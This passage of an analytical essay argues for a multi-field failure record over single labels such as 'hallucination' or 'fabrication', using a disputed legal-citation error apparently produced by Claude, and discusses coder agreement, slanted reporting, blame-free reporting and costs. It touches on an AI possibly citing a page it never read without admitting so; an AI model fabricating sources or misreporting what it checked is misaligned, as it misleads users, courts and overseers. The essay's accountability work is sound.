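Only the mechanism and one of the three remedies are still unsettled. The judge could act and the firm could improve its checks without knowing whether Claude had opened the link.

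The entry about prevention is the most debatable. Chen may have had good reason to rely on the lawyers for formatting, and her part would look smaller still if they added the footnote after she had read the text. Anthropic's part depends on how the error happened. Training Claude to admit that it hadn't read a page would not have helped if Claude had in fact read the page. A neutral reviewer would have to examine both Chen's part and Anthropic's before making the entry final.

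Anthropic developed the model and was also the client of the firm that used it, so nobody on its side had much reason to blame the model rather than the check. The publishers had the opposite interest. Neither side should fill in the mechanism field alone. Someone with the session log could probably identify the mechanism. If the log no longer exists, twenty reruns with the same link would at least show how often the error occurs with and without access to the page.

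### Comparison with a single label

To test this directly, researchers would give the same failures to two groups of coders, one choosing a single label and the other filling in the fields. Until someone does this, the case for the longer record rests on indirect evidence and worked examples.

The longer record won't necessarily produce more agreement. If two coders agree on each of five fields 90% of the time, and their disagreements are independent, they will agree on all five in only 59% of cases, barely more than the 56% in the invented table of slips, gaps and fabrications. But in most of the cases where they disagree, they would differ on only one field, which makes the dispute easier to resolve. If they differ only about the standard, for example, rerunning the model wouldn't help them, and they can go straight to checking what the deployer promised.

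Agreement would also vary between fields. Coders should agree well on the observed failure, which they can check against a transcript, and less well on who could have prevented it, given that doctors agreed poorly on whether adverse events were preventable. Anyone who publishes agreement figures should therefore report one for each field rather than an average.

The longer record is clearly better for repairing a failure that has more than one cause, as in Anthropic's misconfigured tests. In the citation case, the firm would have no reason to change its checks if the record said only "hallucination", and Anthropic would have no reason to change Claude if it said only "citation mistake". A single label works nearly as well and takes far less time when a failure has a known cause and one obvious repair, such as a date that the model gets wrong in one of twenty runs.

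Self-serving labels are harder to prevent. A developer that writes the single label "slip" also suggests that the error was rare, that nobody was much to blame and that a small repair will do. If the record has separate fields, the developer has to give the number of correct reruns and fill in the other fields too, whatever that number is. But a party can still slant the fields it controls. A developer might list every setting that the user changed and mention its own system prompt only briefly. A user might leave out a warning that appeared on the screen. Letting each side add conditions to the other's list would help. So would the dated revisions, because readers could see if a party added a new fact on the day it learned how much money was at stake.

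Courts, insurers and regulators may want a single classification for each case in their statistics. To get one, an adjudicator can apply a published rule to the record, such as counting every case with unsupported specific content as a fabrication. But nobody can recover the record's eight entries from the word "fabrication" alone.

### Fear of blame and unfinished forms

A field that names who could have prevented a failure may discourage people from reporting failures. Doctors, for example, are reluctant to report diagnostic errors when others attribute them to a lack of skill. US aviation regulators address this problem by separating reports from punishment. A pilot who unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it to NASA's confidential reporting system within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, although this doesn't cover accidents or crimes.

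AI companies could similarly promise not to discipline employees for honest mistakes that they report quickly. The employee would fill in only the observed failure and the standard, and someone else would deal with prevention later. The protection should cover only the employee, and the company would still have to compensate users. Where the law imposes liability without fault, as the EU Directive does, a user doesn't need an individual's name to get compensation.

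A stronger objection is that companies may avoid writing frank records because a court could order them to hand these over. Keeping the records confidential inside the company doesn't prevent that. The Directive reduces the benefit of silence, since a court can presume a defect when a developer fails to disclose relevant evidence or to keep logs that the law requires. But a company that never investigates the mechanism behind a failure has less to disclose. Requiring an investigation after the most serious failures would deal with this better than relying on companies to keep frank records voluntarily.

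A more ordinary problem is that busy people skip fields on long forms or copy the same phrase into each. Most failures don't need all eight fields. A short form could ask for the observed failure, the standard and any urgent remedy, while software attaches the model version and the log. The students in the MonitrLLM pilot each submitted about eight reports of a similar kind in two weeks. They were volunteers in a study, so ordinary users would probably submit fewer.

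The full record would be for failures that caused serious harm, that the parties dispute, or that keep recurring. Suppose a company receives 1,000 complaints a month, and the short form takes five minutes to complete and the full record takes three hours. Completing the full record for every complaint would take 3,000 hours. Completing the short form for every complaint and the full record for 20 would take about 143 hours. The company should also complete the full record for a few randomly chosen complaints each month, because some failures that look trivial on the short form may have consequences the user hasn't noticed yet.
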